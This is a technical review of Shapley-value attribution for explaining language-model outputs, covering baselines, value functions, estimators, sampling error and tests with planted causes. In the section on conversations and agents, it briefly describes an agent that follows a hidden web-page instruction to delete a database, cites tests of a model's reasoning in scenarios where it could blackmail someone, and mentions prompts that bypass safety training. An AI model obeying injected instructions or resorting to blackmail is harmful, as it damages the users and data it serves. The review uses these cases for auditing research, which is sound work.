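Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unlikely altered text is under Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. They took 200 film-review sentences and replaced between 10 and 50 per cent of the tokens in each. They counted an altered sentence as unfamiliar if its likelihood under the model was lower than that of 99 per cent of the original sentences. They tested a general version, trained to follow instructions, and a version fine-tuned to classify these reviews. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar sentences. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which tokens to replace and, in the last row, three rewriting models.

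| Replacement | General model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 20–81 | 0.3–2.3 |
| Mask token | 93–99 | 0–0.5 |
| Token for an unknown word | 97–100 | 0.6–1.8 |
| Blocked attention | 63–81 | 0–0.1 |
| Fluent rewriting by another model | 1–11 | 0.4–2.0 |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain the fine-tuned model's low figures by citing earlier findings that fine-tuning on one task weakens a model's general language ability. The model would need that ability to detect the damage in the altered sentences, so its low figures don't mean that those sentences were normal English. Chatbots are usually more like the general model.

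A Shapley calculation will probably produce stranger text than this experiment did. It gives each coalition size equal weight, so about half of the weight falls on prompts with more than half of their features missing. This matters less when the features are whole documents, because the remaining documents still read normally. Unfamiliar text doesn't always lead to a misleading output, and larger models may be less affected by gaps.

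*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that masks are harmless because they cancel a word's meaning without pushing the model outside its normal range. This is plausible for BERT, which saw masks throughout its training. Training a model to predict the next word does little to teach it what a mask means, and the results for Gemma suggest that the claim needs testing on each model. The choice of replacement matters even for BERT-like models. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) reports that replacing words with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than replacing them with masks. It recommends training the model on texts with gaps as well, but that won't help someone auditing a deployed chatbot, because the retrained model would be a different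 one.

There is less evidence on how much the replacement changes the conclusions people draw. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used each replacement to rank several attribution methods by faithfulness. For the general model, the three rewriting models produced similar rankings, while the other replacements agreed poorly. *SyntaxShap* (2024) found a smaller effect. On Mistral 7B, blocking attention and inserting random tokens gave nearly the same results, and the order of the attribution methods did not change. These findings may be compatible, because *SyntaxShap* compared overall scores and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh compared rankings one sentence at a time. An auditor explaining a single harmful reply also relies on the result for one text, and would be wise to repeat the calculation with a second kind of replacement.

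### The number to be explained

The value function v needs a number, and a reply is text. One solution is to keep the original reply and measure how likely the model would be to write it from the altered prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the log-probability over the reply's ℓ tokens:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid x_S,\, y_{<t})$$

Here x_S is the prompt with only the features in S, y_t is token t of the original reply, and y_{<t} is the part of the reply before it. Computing this requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

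Without that access, an auditor can let the model write a new reply for each coalition and measure its similarity to the original. Naudot and colleagues do this by turning both replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and comparing the lists. But similarity measures whether the reply has survived, which is a different matter from whether it is harmful. Suppose the insulting chatbot gives these replies (again, the replies and figures are invented):

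| Deleted from the prompt | Reply | Similarity to the original | Insulting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Your parcel is late because you can't spell your own address. | 1.0 | Yes |
| Persona | Your parcel is late because the courier misread your address. | 0.9 | No |
| Date | Only an idiot would trust us with a parcel. | 0.3 | Yes |

If v is similarity, deleting the persona lowers it by 0.1 and deleting the date lowers it by 0.7, so the date looks responsible. If v is the presence of an insult, deleting the persona removes the insult and deleting the date has no effect. The log-probability of the original reply has the same weakness as similarity, since deleting the date could make that exact sentence unlikely while the model still insults people in other words.

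*TracLLM* (2025), a method for finding which passages in a very long prompt led to an output, uses the strictest form of similarity. Its value function v is 1 if the model gives the same output again and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that a block of text containing a responsible passage gets a Shapley value above zero, whether one such passage is enough to produce the output or all of them are needed. This helps an auditor find the block, but exact matching suits short answers better than long replies, which a model might rarely repeat word for word.

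Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared how several such measures ranked parts of the input. The rank correlation between two of the similarity measures was 0.75 on summarisation and 0.83 on question answering. The rankings from log-probability clearly differed from the rest. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more people thought a similarity measure explained the model's summary better than log-probability did. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that the survey measured people's perceptions, and an explanation can be convincing without being correct.

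The target can determine whether a score is positive or negative. Chen and Guo kept or deleted the words "AI" and "lending" in the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" and recorded the probability a classifier assigned to each of two industries.

| Words present | Neither | AI | lending | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Finance | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

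For the output "technology", the word "AI" has a Shapley value of 0.55 and "lending" has −0.22. For the output "finance", "AI" has −0.31 and "lending" has 0.48. An auditor who asks which words mattered without naming the output could get either set of values.

An attribution can explain harm only if v measures harm. For each coalition, a person or a second model can judge whether new replies are harmful, although the judge's mistakes then affect the scores. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting the sources behind a search answer, is meant to avoid the instability of judging a new answer for every set of sources. A model instead breaks the original answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point, and the Shapley values are computed from those ratings by a fixed calculation. This is more stable and takes less computation, but it does not measure what the model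 would have written without a source, so a website may get credit for supporting a dangerous claim that the model would have made anyway.

### A favourable case in financial text

These choices are easier in some applications than in others. Chen and Guo argue that Shapley values with a fixed baseline give reliable explanations of financial text. Their first example uses FinBERT, a model that rates the tone of a text from −1 to 1. FinBERT scored a sentence about a company's strong earnings for the quarter at 0.94 and a neutral baseline sentence at −0.04. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" received 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and the reference to the quarter −0.02. When they replaced "strong" with "stable", the new word received 0.57 and "earnings" rose to 0.34. Chen and Guo suggest that "stable" is vague until the reader knows what is stable.

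They then prove that the method has several properties a financial analyst would expect. If a word raises the output relative to its baseline in every context, its score can't be negative. If one word always raises the output at least as much as another in the same position, it gets at least as much credit. Similar results hold for two different words in one model, and for the same word in two models. But comparing different words across different models isn't valid in general, so an analyst can't use the scores to decide whether gross margin matters more for Tesla than earnings do for Amazon.

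The proofs work because a Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, and an average of positive numbers is positive. The properties they establish are a reasonable minimum test, but plain removal effects also pass it, so the properties give no reason to prefer Shapley values. The condition that a word has the same kind of effect in every context is also demanding. In the chatbot example, the persona meets it because it never lowers the chance of an insult, but the line asking for dry humour fails it because it raised the chance in one context and lowered it in another.

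Chen and Guo's larger experiment applied the method to three companies' risk disclosures, with whole headings as the features. GPT-5.2 gave Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report the maximum rating of 10, of which 4.04 was attributed to credit risk and 2.75 to market and liquidity risk. The bank collapsed in March 2023, after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds and depositors had rushed to withdraw. Chen and Guo regard the scores as consistent with this, but market and liquidity risk, the heading closest to the actual cause, came second. Wells Fargo, which did not collapse, also got a 10. The scores explain how GPT-5.2 rated the documents, but they don't show that the ratings were accurate. They did well as explanations in a removal test, where deleting the highest-scoring headings changed the rating much more than deleting the lowest-scoring ones.

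Chen and Guo used the baseline sensibly for the third company, the shoe manufacturer Crocs. They replaced absent headings with the previous year's text and asked the model to rate how much the risk had changed. Financial and accounting risks received 2.80, largely because the company had taken on debt for an acquisition. Economic risks received −0.70 as the pandemic eased. With an empty baseline, the scores would have explained the level of risk instead of the change.

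These reports are close to an ideal setting for Shapley attribution. Companies divide them into about five headings on average, so 32 coalitions are enough for an exact calculation. A report still makes sense with a heading missing, and the output is already a number. An auditor with a prompt made of a few separate documents and a clear measure of harm is in a similar position.

### The Attribution Contract

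A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. In replies longer than a single rating, as most are, the model's earlier words are therefore both outputs and inputs, which complicates attribution further. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract*, argues that many disagreements about attribution come from leaving such matters unstated, and proposes that every attribution specify five things, whose initials spell "scope".

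| Element | What it specifies | Example for the insulting chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number to divide | The probability that the reply is insulting |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed | None of the reply, as the model writes a new one each time |
| Output | The token, passage or reply to explain | The whole reply |
| Process | How the model generates text | One token after another |
| Eligible features | The parts that can receive credit | The persona, the complaint and the date |

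Nguyen illustrates the idea with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all the earlier text can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If only the English words can receive credit and the French words before "noir" stay fixed, most of it goes to "black", even though the model, text and attribution method are the same.

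Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating credit for the model's own words as an answer about the prompt. In his main example, a model's summary of a document names a person or thing that the document doesn't mention. A practitioner calculates attributions for the invented name over the document and the summary so far. The words just before the name get most of the credit and the document gets little, so the practitioner concludes that the document did not influence the name. But the attributions show only which text helped to predict the next token. To find out which parts of the document explain the invented name, the practitioner should attribute the name's log-probability to the document only, keeping the summary up to that point fixed.

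The corrected version can still miss influence that passes through text the model has already written. Suppose an ambiguous sentence in the document led the model to write that a minister had resigned, and this led it to invent a successor. If the practitioner holds the claim about the resignation constant in the summary, the ambiguous sentence may get hardly any credit, even though it led to the error. To capture that influence, the practitioner has to include the claim in the output to be explained, or let the model write the summary again.

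Nguyen treats rescoring the original text and generating new text as separate contracts. His three worked settings for models that write one token at a time all score existing text. An auditor who wants to know how often a prompt leads to harm needs new replies, which a contract can also specify. The argument is conceptual, and Nguyen doesn't measure how often people make the mistake. It is still useful in practice because, as Nguyen notes, two common software packages, Inseq and Captum, typically explain the next token and allow the model's earlier words to receive credit, so their users could easily make the mistake.

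### Conversations and agents

Naudot and colleagues limit their method to single exchanges. In a long conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of the prompt. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, and its inputs also include plans it wrote and results the tools returned.

Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to delete a customer database, copies the instruction into its plan, and then deletes the database. If the auditor keeps the transcript fixed and treats the page and the plan as features, either one might be enough to make the agent delete the database. If so, each scores 1/2, as in the either-suffices game, and removing the page alone has no effect. If the auditor instead removes the page and runs the agent again from that point, the agent neither writes the plan nor deletes the database, so the page gets all the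 credit. An investigator might well need both calculations, the first to explain the final step and the second to explain how the incident began.

Replacing the model's own words is also difficult. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes tests that inserted sentences into the reasoning a model writes before it acts, in scenarios where it could blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on what the model did, while sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced in repeated runs had larger and more consistent effects. An auditor who swaps part of a plan for text the model would never write could wrongly conclude that the plan hardly mattered.

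Tool results can't vary independently of the tool calls that produced them. If the auditor deletes a search query but keeps its results, the transcript contains results for a search that doesn't appear in it. It is more realistic to treat the query and its results as one feature, or to rerun the agent from the point of the deletion. Rerunning the agent requires a copy of the files, web pages and other systems as they were during the original run, because a change to a web page, for example, may also change the agent's behaviour.

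## Measurements of sampling error and output randomness

An exact Shapley calculation runs the model once for every coalition, or 1,024 times for 10 features and more than a million times for 20. A set of company instructions with 50 sentences has over a quadrillion coalitions, so an auditor has to estimate the scores from a sample. A language model adds a second source of error because it can give different replies to the same prompt. Both errors shrink with more runs, unlike the error from a badly chosen value function, and the auditor can measure their size.

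### Sampling orders of arrival

Permutation sampling follows Shapley's definition directly. The analyst draws a random order of the features, starts from the empty prompt, adds the features one at a time and records how much v changes at each step. The estimate for each feature is the average change in v when that feature is added, taken over m orders. With n features, each order needs n − 1 new runs, since all orders share the same empty and full prompts.

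In the insulting chatbot example, a single order gives the persona a credit of either 0 or 0.8, while its Shapley value is 0.4. But the changes along any order add up to 0.9, so the estimates satisfy efficiency after one order, however inaccurate they are. A correct total is not evidence that the auditor has sampled enough orders. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

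### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP, SHAP's general-purpose algorithm, turns the problem into a regression. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, set out the steps. The analyst looks for an additive model

$$u(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i$$

that comes as close as possible to v. The intercept β₀ has to equal the value of the empty coalition, and the coefficients have to add up to v(all features) minus v(no features). For every other coalition, the squared difference between u(S) and v(S) counts with weight

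$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

If the regression includes every coalition, the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to the regression's weights, runs the model on each one, and fits the coefficients to the results.

With three features, the six coalitions other than the empty and full ones all have the same weight. For the persona (A), a coefficient of 0 would match v(A), while 0.8 would match v(BC), because the three coefficients must sum to 0.9 and v(BC) is 0.1. The least-squares fit is midway between them, at 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the complaint, from v(B) and v(AC), and 0 for the date, from v(C) and v(AB).

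If the sample contains only A and BC, the persona still gets 0.4, but the data don't determine how to split the remaining 0.5 between the complaint and the date. Software that splits it evenly would give 0.25 to the date line, which never changes anything. Permutation sampling would avoid this mistake because the date adds 0 in every order.

Covert and Lee also compared KernelSHAP with a version they could prove to be unbiased, meaning correct on average. They used each version to explain the same prediction from census income data 250 times. Almost all the error in both came from variation between runs. KernelSHAP varied much less and had practically no bias, so they recommend it over the unbiased version. An auditor who repeats the calculation will therefore see most of its error in the differences between the results.

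Their other improvement is paired sampling, which runs the complement of every sampled coalition as well (BC whenever the sample contains A). Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works so well. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(N \setminus S)}{2}$$

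The even part has no effect on the Shapley values because feature i's contribution when it joins S cancels its contribution when it joins the other features outside S, and the two have the same weight. Pairing removes the even part from the regression, so the even part can't add noise. When features interact only two at a time, as the persona and the complaint do, running any order together with its reverse gives the exact scores. Some error remains when three or more features interact.

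### Leverage scores and later estimators

KernelSHAP is more likely to sample very small and very large coalitions. With 50 features, 23 per cent of its draws contain either a single feature or all but one. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, instead use leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row of data matters to a regression. Sampling by these scores amounts to choosing a coalition size with equal probability, then choosing a random coalition of that size. This reduces the share of draws from the two extreme sizes to 4 per cent.

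Their estimator, Leverage SHAP, has a guarantee. With a number of runs of order n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ), the estimates satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\lVert \hat\phi - \phi \rVert^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\lVert \phi \rVert^2$$

The left side is the sum of the squared errors, and the last factor on the right is the sum of the squared scores. γ measures how poorly the best additive model fits v. On four small tabular datasets, at least three-quarters of the predictions that Musco and Witter examined had γ below 1. For the insulting chatbot, γ is about 2.3 because most of the harm comes from an interaction. The guarantee is therefore weaker for harms that depend on combinations, which may be the ones an auditor most wants to explain. When all the scores are equal, as in the both-needed game, γ is undefined.

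No estimator can guarantee a small percentage error for every feature. Musco and Witter give the example of a v that is 0 everywhere except for one coalition. Distinguishing it from a v that is 0 everywhere requires finding that coalition, which can take nearly 2ⁿ runs when the model is unknown. A chatbot might have such a coalition if one exact combination of passages bypassed its safety training. Those passages would usually have tiny Shapley values, so missing the coalition would cause only a small absolute error. But an auditor looking for rare triggers is unlikely to find them by sampling coalitions.

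In tests on tree models, whose exact scores are quick to calculate, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's optimised KernelSHAP. On census income data, with 12 features and about 120 runs, Leverage SHAP's squared error averaged 0.4 per cent of the sum of the squared scores, compared with 1 per cent for the library's version and 6 per cent for plain KernelSHAP. The advantage over the library's version mostly disappeared when Musco and Witter added enough random noise to v to dominate the error, which matters for language models because each reply is noisy.

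More recent work improves both the theory and the estimates. *Adalina* includes a proof that removes a factor of log n from the number of runs needed. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that sample sizes of order n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP and n log² n for Leverage SHAP are sufficient for the usual large-sample error formulas to be trustworthy. These results describe how the number of runs grows with n but omit the constant needed to calculate an actual number.

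Fumagalli and colleagues' estimator, OddSHAP, fits decision trees to the sampled coalitions to find the most important odd-sized interactions, then adds these to the regression. RegressionMSR, a 2025 method, also fits trees but then corrects for the trees' errors. The table shows the typical error per score with about 100 coalitions per feature, calculated as the square root of the paper's mean squared error. The first column is for DistilBERT, a small language model, classifying the sentiment of film-review excerpts. The two columns use different output scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

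| Estimator | Film reviews, 14 tokens | Health survey, 79 columns |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.025 | 0.059 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| OddSHAP | 0.007 | 0.008 |

Good results on tabular data don't always carry over to text. One competing method assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. It was nearly exact for several tree models, but for DistilBERT its typical error was 0.04, larger than that of permutation sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute this to the larger interactions in neural networks. All these tests used models that always give the same output for the same input, so they measure only sampling error.

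### A budget for fifty features

Suppose an auditor wants every one of 50 scores to be within 0.05 of its true value, with 95 per cent confidence. If v is a probability, each marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers can stray from its expected value, then gives for m random orders

$$P\bigl(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$$

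To cover all n features, the auditor multiplies the right side by n and sets the result equal to the acceptable risk δ. Solving for m gives

$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta} = \frac{2}{0.05^2}\,\ln\frac{100}{0.05} \approx 6{,}080$$

At 49 new runs per order, that is roughly 300,000 model calls to explain one output.

This is a worst case, because the inequality has to hold even when contributions jump between −1 and 1. *Adalina* also states a bound with explicit constants for the unbiased version of KernelSHAP. That bound comes to about 46,000 calls if the auditor accepts a root-mean-square error of 0.05 across the features, instead of limiting the error on each one to 0.05.

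Most features' marginal contributions vary much less than in the worst case. If a feature's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 100 orders give a standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) of 0.3/√100 = 0.03. Under a normal approximation, estimating 50 such features to within 0.05 would take about 390 orders, or 19,000 calls.

Ranking features is harder than estimating their scores. Suppose two features have true scores of 0.10 and 0.08. With 100 orders and independent errors, the lower-scoring feature ranks first about a third of the time. The gap of 0.02 reaches twice its standard error only after 1,800 orders, or about 88,000 calls. A list of the ten most influential sentences in a prompt will often contain several gaps that small, and an auditor who can't run enough calls to resolve them should report those sentences as tied.

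### Random replies

So far v has been a known number, but in practice an auditor sees replies, each of which either is or isn't an insult. Naudot and colleagues analysed what happens to the Shapley properties when a program samples a new reply each time a coalition's value appears in the formula.

Without the date, the chatbot's prompt has only the persona and the complaint. The program runs the complaint alone to calculate the complaint's score and happens to get an insult, which counts as 1. It runs the complaint alone again to calculate the persona's score and gets a polite reply, which counts as 0. If the full prompt produces an insult both times, and the persona alone and the empty prompt never do, the complaint scores 1 and the persona 1/2. These add up to 1.5, but the difference between the full and empty prompts is only 1. Normally the value of the complaint alone is added in one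 score and subtracted in the other, so it cancels, but here the two runs gave different values.

Efficiency still holds in expectation, because both replies come from the same distribution and their expected values cancel. Repeating each prompt and averaging the results reduces the discrepancy but, as Naudot and colleagues note, never guarantees an exact total in a single run.

Caching restores efficiency by storing the first reply to each coalition and reusing it wherever the formula needs that coalition. It also cuts the number of replies for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. But in the example, the result depends on a single stored reply. If the complaint alone produced an insult, the complaint scores 1 and the persona 0. If not, they score 1/2 each. The expected scores are 0.5 for the complaint and 0.4 for the persona, but both cached results add up to exactly 1, so the total gives no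 sign of the randomness. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is. Setting the model to always choose its most likely next word has a similar drawback if the deployed chatbot doesn't work that way.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini suggested a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. The cached scores were closer to the uncached scores than the faster methods' scores were. But the uncached scores, which served as the gold standard, were a single random draw, so the result is useful for comparing methods but doesn't measure how far any of them was from the expected scores.

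For a fixed number of replies, sampling new orders usually reduces the standard error more than repeating prompts within the same orders. In the three-feature chatbot, 100 random orders with exact values would give the persona's score a standard error of 0.04. Using one fresh reply per step instead of exact values raises this only to 0.05, whereas using the same 400 replies on ten orders, with ten replies per step, gives 0.13. The auditor needs an accurate average across coalitions, not an accurate v for each one. With so few features, running all eight prompts 50 times each is better still, giving a standard error of about 0.02. The Hoeffding budget also applies to fresh single replies, since the difference between two yes-or-no results always lies between −1 and 1. The empty and full prompts then need new replies for every order too, which raises the total to about 310,000.

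Naudot and colleagues also examine a sliding window, which varies a few neighbouring features at a time and keeps everything else in the prompt. It takes far less computation but breaks both efficiency and symmetry. Their counterexample has four features, a, b, c and d. The coalitions ab and bc are worth 1, the full set is worth 2 and all others are worth 0, so a and c are interchangeable. With a window of two, their algorithm gives a and b 1 each, c 3/4 and d 1/2. The printed proof has different numbers but reaches the same conclusion. The properties fail because a feature's score depends on which neighbours share its window. In the earlier medical prompt, which contains five copies of a false claim, a window too small to cover all five always leaves the claim in place, so every copy scores zero.

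### What TokenSHAP calculates

Some tools named after Shapley values don't calculate them. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) proposes a way to score each token in a prompt. The published algorithm runs the prompt with each token deleted in turn, adds a random sample of other token combinations, and compares the wording of every new reply with the original reply. A token's score is the average similarity for prompts that include it minus the average for prompts that don't.

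Over all coalitions, that difference is the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory:

$$B_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. Suppose a harm occurs only when three features are all present. Only one of the four coalitions that include a given feature produces the harm, and no coalition without that feature does. Each feature has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a Shapley value of 1/3. The Banzhaf values add up to 3/4 rather than 1, so they violate efficiency. If ten features are all necessary, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/512 and a Shapley value of 1/10.

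Horovicz and Goldshmidt normalise their scores at the end, but this can't correct a difference in ranking between Shapley and Banzhaf values. Suppose three features add 0.7 to the probability of harm only when all three are present, and a fourth adds 0.2 on its own. The fourth feature has a Shapley value and a Banzhaf value of 0.2. The other three each have a Shapley value of 0.23 and a Banzhaf value of 0.175, so they rank above the fourth by Shapley value and below it by Banzhaf value.

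If the sample contains only the prompts with one token deleted, the scores are simpler still. Write s_i for the similarity after deleting token i, and T for the sum of all n similarities. The score is then

$$\frac{T - s_i}{n-1} - s_i = \frac{T - n\,s_i}{n-1}$$

T and n are the same for every token, so the token with the lowest s_i comes first, and the order is the same as a ranking by removal effect.

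As printed, the algorithm runs only the n single deletions. It sets the total number of combinations to the smaller of n and a chosen fraction of all possible combinations, which leaves none to sample after those deletions. "Smaller" is probably a slip for "larger", because the fraction made a difference in the paper's experiments. Accuracy rose above that of single deletions only when the fraction reached 0.4, which means about 420,000 replies for a prompt of 20 tokens. A user who can't generate that many will get something close to removal effects anyway. These may well be what an auditor needs to prevent a harm, but the auditor should call them removal effects. The method gives low scores to random inserted words, but removal effects could do the same, so this result doesn't show which quantity it measures. Anyone who uses the software should check which version of the algorithm it runs.

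### Few samples, or a different model

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, try to estimate Shapley values from very few coalitions. Their measure, CC-SHAP, checks whether the input tokens that contribute to a model's answer also contribute to the explanation it writes for that answer. They sample 2p + 1 coalitions for p tokens, so a 50-token question gets 101. With permutation sampling, that would cover only about two orderings of the tokens, and a standard deviation of 0.3 would give a standard error of 0.21. A regression would make better use of the same runs, but the estimators in the table above had about 50 times as many runs per feature.

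Noise can bias the comparison as well as make it less precise. If independent noise accounts for half of the variation in each set of scores, two sets that truly match will show a correlation of only about 0.5, and the model's explanation will look inconsistent with its answer when it isn't. A low CC-SHAP score should therefore be recalculated with more coalitions before it is treated as a fact about the model. If both calculations use the same sampled coalitions, they may share some errors, which could make the match look too good.

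*TokenShapley* avoids sampling error by computing exact Shapley values for a simpler system. For each token in the context, it stores a numerical representation of the text before that token. To explain a word in the reply, it finds the stored entries whose preceding text is most similar to the text before that word, then predicts the word by a vote among their tokens. The value function v is 1 if the vote picks the word the language model wrote and 0 otherwise. Computing exact Shapley values for this nearest-neighbour vote takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of tokens, instead of an exponential number.

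The scores are exact for the vote, but the language model didn't generate its words by that vote. A context token can raise the vote for a word only if it is the same token as that word. If the chatbot calls a customer an idiot, the instruction to play a sharp-tongued comedian can't get positive credit, because it doesn't contain the word "idiot". The customer's complaint could get a lot of credit if it used the word. The method is much better suited to finding where a number or a name came from. In the paper's own tests, it was 11 to 23 per cent more accurate than competing methods at this kind of attribution on two benchmarks, and it had a perfect score at retrieving stored values. An auditor can use it to find supporting text, but not to identify which instruction changed the model's behaviour.

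### Measuring the noise

Permutation sampling provides error bars with almost no extra computation. Each of the m sampled permutations gives one change in the model's output for each feature, and the standard error of a feature's estimated Shapley value is the standard deviation of its changes divided by √m. The estimate plus or minus two standard errors is an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval. For KernelSHAP, whose formula is harder to analyse, Covert and Lee developed ways to estimate the uncertainty and to decide when the sample is large enough. Repeating the whole calculation with new random draws is a cruder check, but it works for any estimator.

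The repeats need new replies as well as new coalitions. If the auditor reuses cached replies, the confidence interval leaves out the randomness of the replies. In the extreme case, a program that has stored one reply for every coalition will return identical scores on every repeat, with an apparent error of zero. Testing more features also produces more false positives. In a prompt with 50 features that have no effect, two or three will typically have 95 per cent intervals that exclude zero.

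An auditor can also add a line that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the office door, and treat it as a feature. Its true score is zero, so any other score is noise. The null player property doesn't rule out this noise, because it applies only if the recorded values are the same with and without the line, and random replies will differ. If the door line scores 0.06, the auditor has little reason to trust a score of 0.05 for another sentence. Adding several such lines gives a better estimate of the spread, since a single line might score close to zero by chance.

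An irrelevant line can understate the error for features that do matter. With exact values, permutation sampling gives the chatbot's date line a score of exactly zero after a single order, when the persona's estimate is still off by 0.4. With fresh replies and 100 orders, the standard error is 0.03 for the date and 0.05 for the persona, whose score, unlike the date's, also varies with its position in the order. The date line's error is therefore only a minimum for the other features, and the auditor still needs confidence intervals for them. The date line may also have a small effect of its own, because almost any added text can slightly change what a language model writes.

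When v is similarity to the original reply, the auditor should also rerun the full prompt several times. Suppose fresh replies to the unchanged prompt have an average similarity of 0.7 to the original. If the auditor assumes that the full prompt always scores 1, deleting any token that has no effect will appear to lower the score by about 0.3, and the auditor could mistake the model's ordinary variation for the effect of the missing token.

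## Tests with a known cause placed in the prompt

An auditor can measure noise by adding an irrelevant line to the prompt, such as one about the colour of the office door. Researchers also test whether an attribution method works at all by adding text whose effect they already know, calculating the scores and checking where that text ranks. The text can be a cause, such as a false statement that leads the model to a wrong answer, or irrelevant, such as a sentence about zebras in a request for computer code. A good method should rank causes at the top and irrelevant text at the bottom.

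### What a planted cause can show

When a chatbot insults a customer in response to a natural prompt, nobody knows beforehand which sentence was responsible, so nobody can mark an attribution right or wrong. An experimenter who plants a cause can run the prompt with and without it and confirm that it changed the output. If an attribution method misses a passage that changed the answer by itself, an auditor has little reason to trust it to find subtler causes.

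Success is weaker evidence, because experimenters usually plant short passages that have a strong effect and don't fit the text around them. Natural causes can be spread across several parts of the prompt. The chatbot's insults depended on both a persona and a complaint, and a harsh tone could also build up over twenty mild instructions, none of which stands out.

The cause may also lie outside the prompt. Tests with a planted cause do not cover this case, because the cause is always among the items being ranked. Suppose a badly trained chatbot insults 85 per cent of customers with no instructions and 90 per cent with the full prompt. The prompt adds only 5 percentage points, but a ranking of its sentences still puts one of them first. *TracLLM* suggests checking for this by measuring how likely the output is without any context.

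### Irrelevant words and sentences

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words at random places in prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for language models. They then subtracted the average score of the inserted words from the average score of the original words. A larger difference is better, because the inserted words are irrelevant.

| Source of the scores | Gap in average score |
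|---|---|
| TokenSHAP | 0.033 |
| Llama 3, asked to rate the tokens | 0.019 |
| Random numbers | 0.017 |

Random scores don't depend on whether a word was inserted, so the gap between original and inserted words should be close to zero. It is 0.017, half the size of TokenSHAP's. Chance alone may produce gaps of this size in the test, or the procedure may favour original words whatever the method. Such a bias could arise if longer prompts, where each word gets a smaller share, also received proportionally more insertions. TokenSHAP's gap is only 0.016 larger than the random one. Horovicz and Goldshmidt call TokenSHAP the most reliable of the three, but they report neither the number of prompts nor a significance test.

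They also don't report checking that the inserted words left the replies unchanged. If someone inserts "volcano" into a request for a bedtime story, the story may well contain a volcano. A high score for the word would then be correct, but the test would count it as a mistake.

In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested their method, FeatureSHAP, which builds on TokenSHAP but scores whole requirements or blocks of code. They used it on GPT-4.1-nano and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, which either wrote Python code from instructions or summarised existing code. They added one of 20 nonsensical sentences to each prompt and kept the prompt only if the output stayed exactly the same.

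Of the about 990 code-writing instructions with few enough parts for the calculation, between 127 and 395 passed the filter, depending on the model. So a sentence about zebras usually changed the code at least slightly, although some of the changes may come from variation between runs. The prompts that passed are those whose outputs are hardest to change, which makes the test easier.

The scores for each prompt add up to 1. For code writing, the nonsensical sentence's average score was 0.010 to 0.029 with FeatureSHAP, 0.044 to 0.102 with TokenSHAP and 0.161 to 0.180 with random numbers. In a harder version, Vitale and colleagues inserted a requirement from another programming task. FeatureSHAP's averages for the two tasks ranged from 0.009 to 0.035. Vitale and colleagues also asked GPT-5-mini to read each prompt and output and divide the credit, and its averages ranged from 0.014 to 0.031.

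GPT-5-mini never ran the model whose output it was explaining. It probably did well by spotting the sentence that didn't belong, and Vitale and colleagues point this out in FeatureSHAP's favour. But if a reader can pass a test without any information about the model's behaviour, passing is poor evidence that an attribution describes that behaviour.

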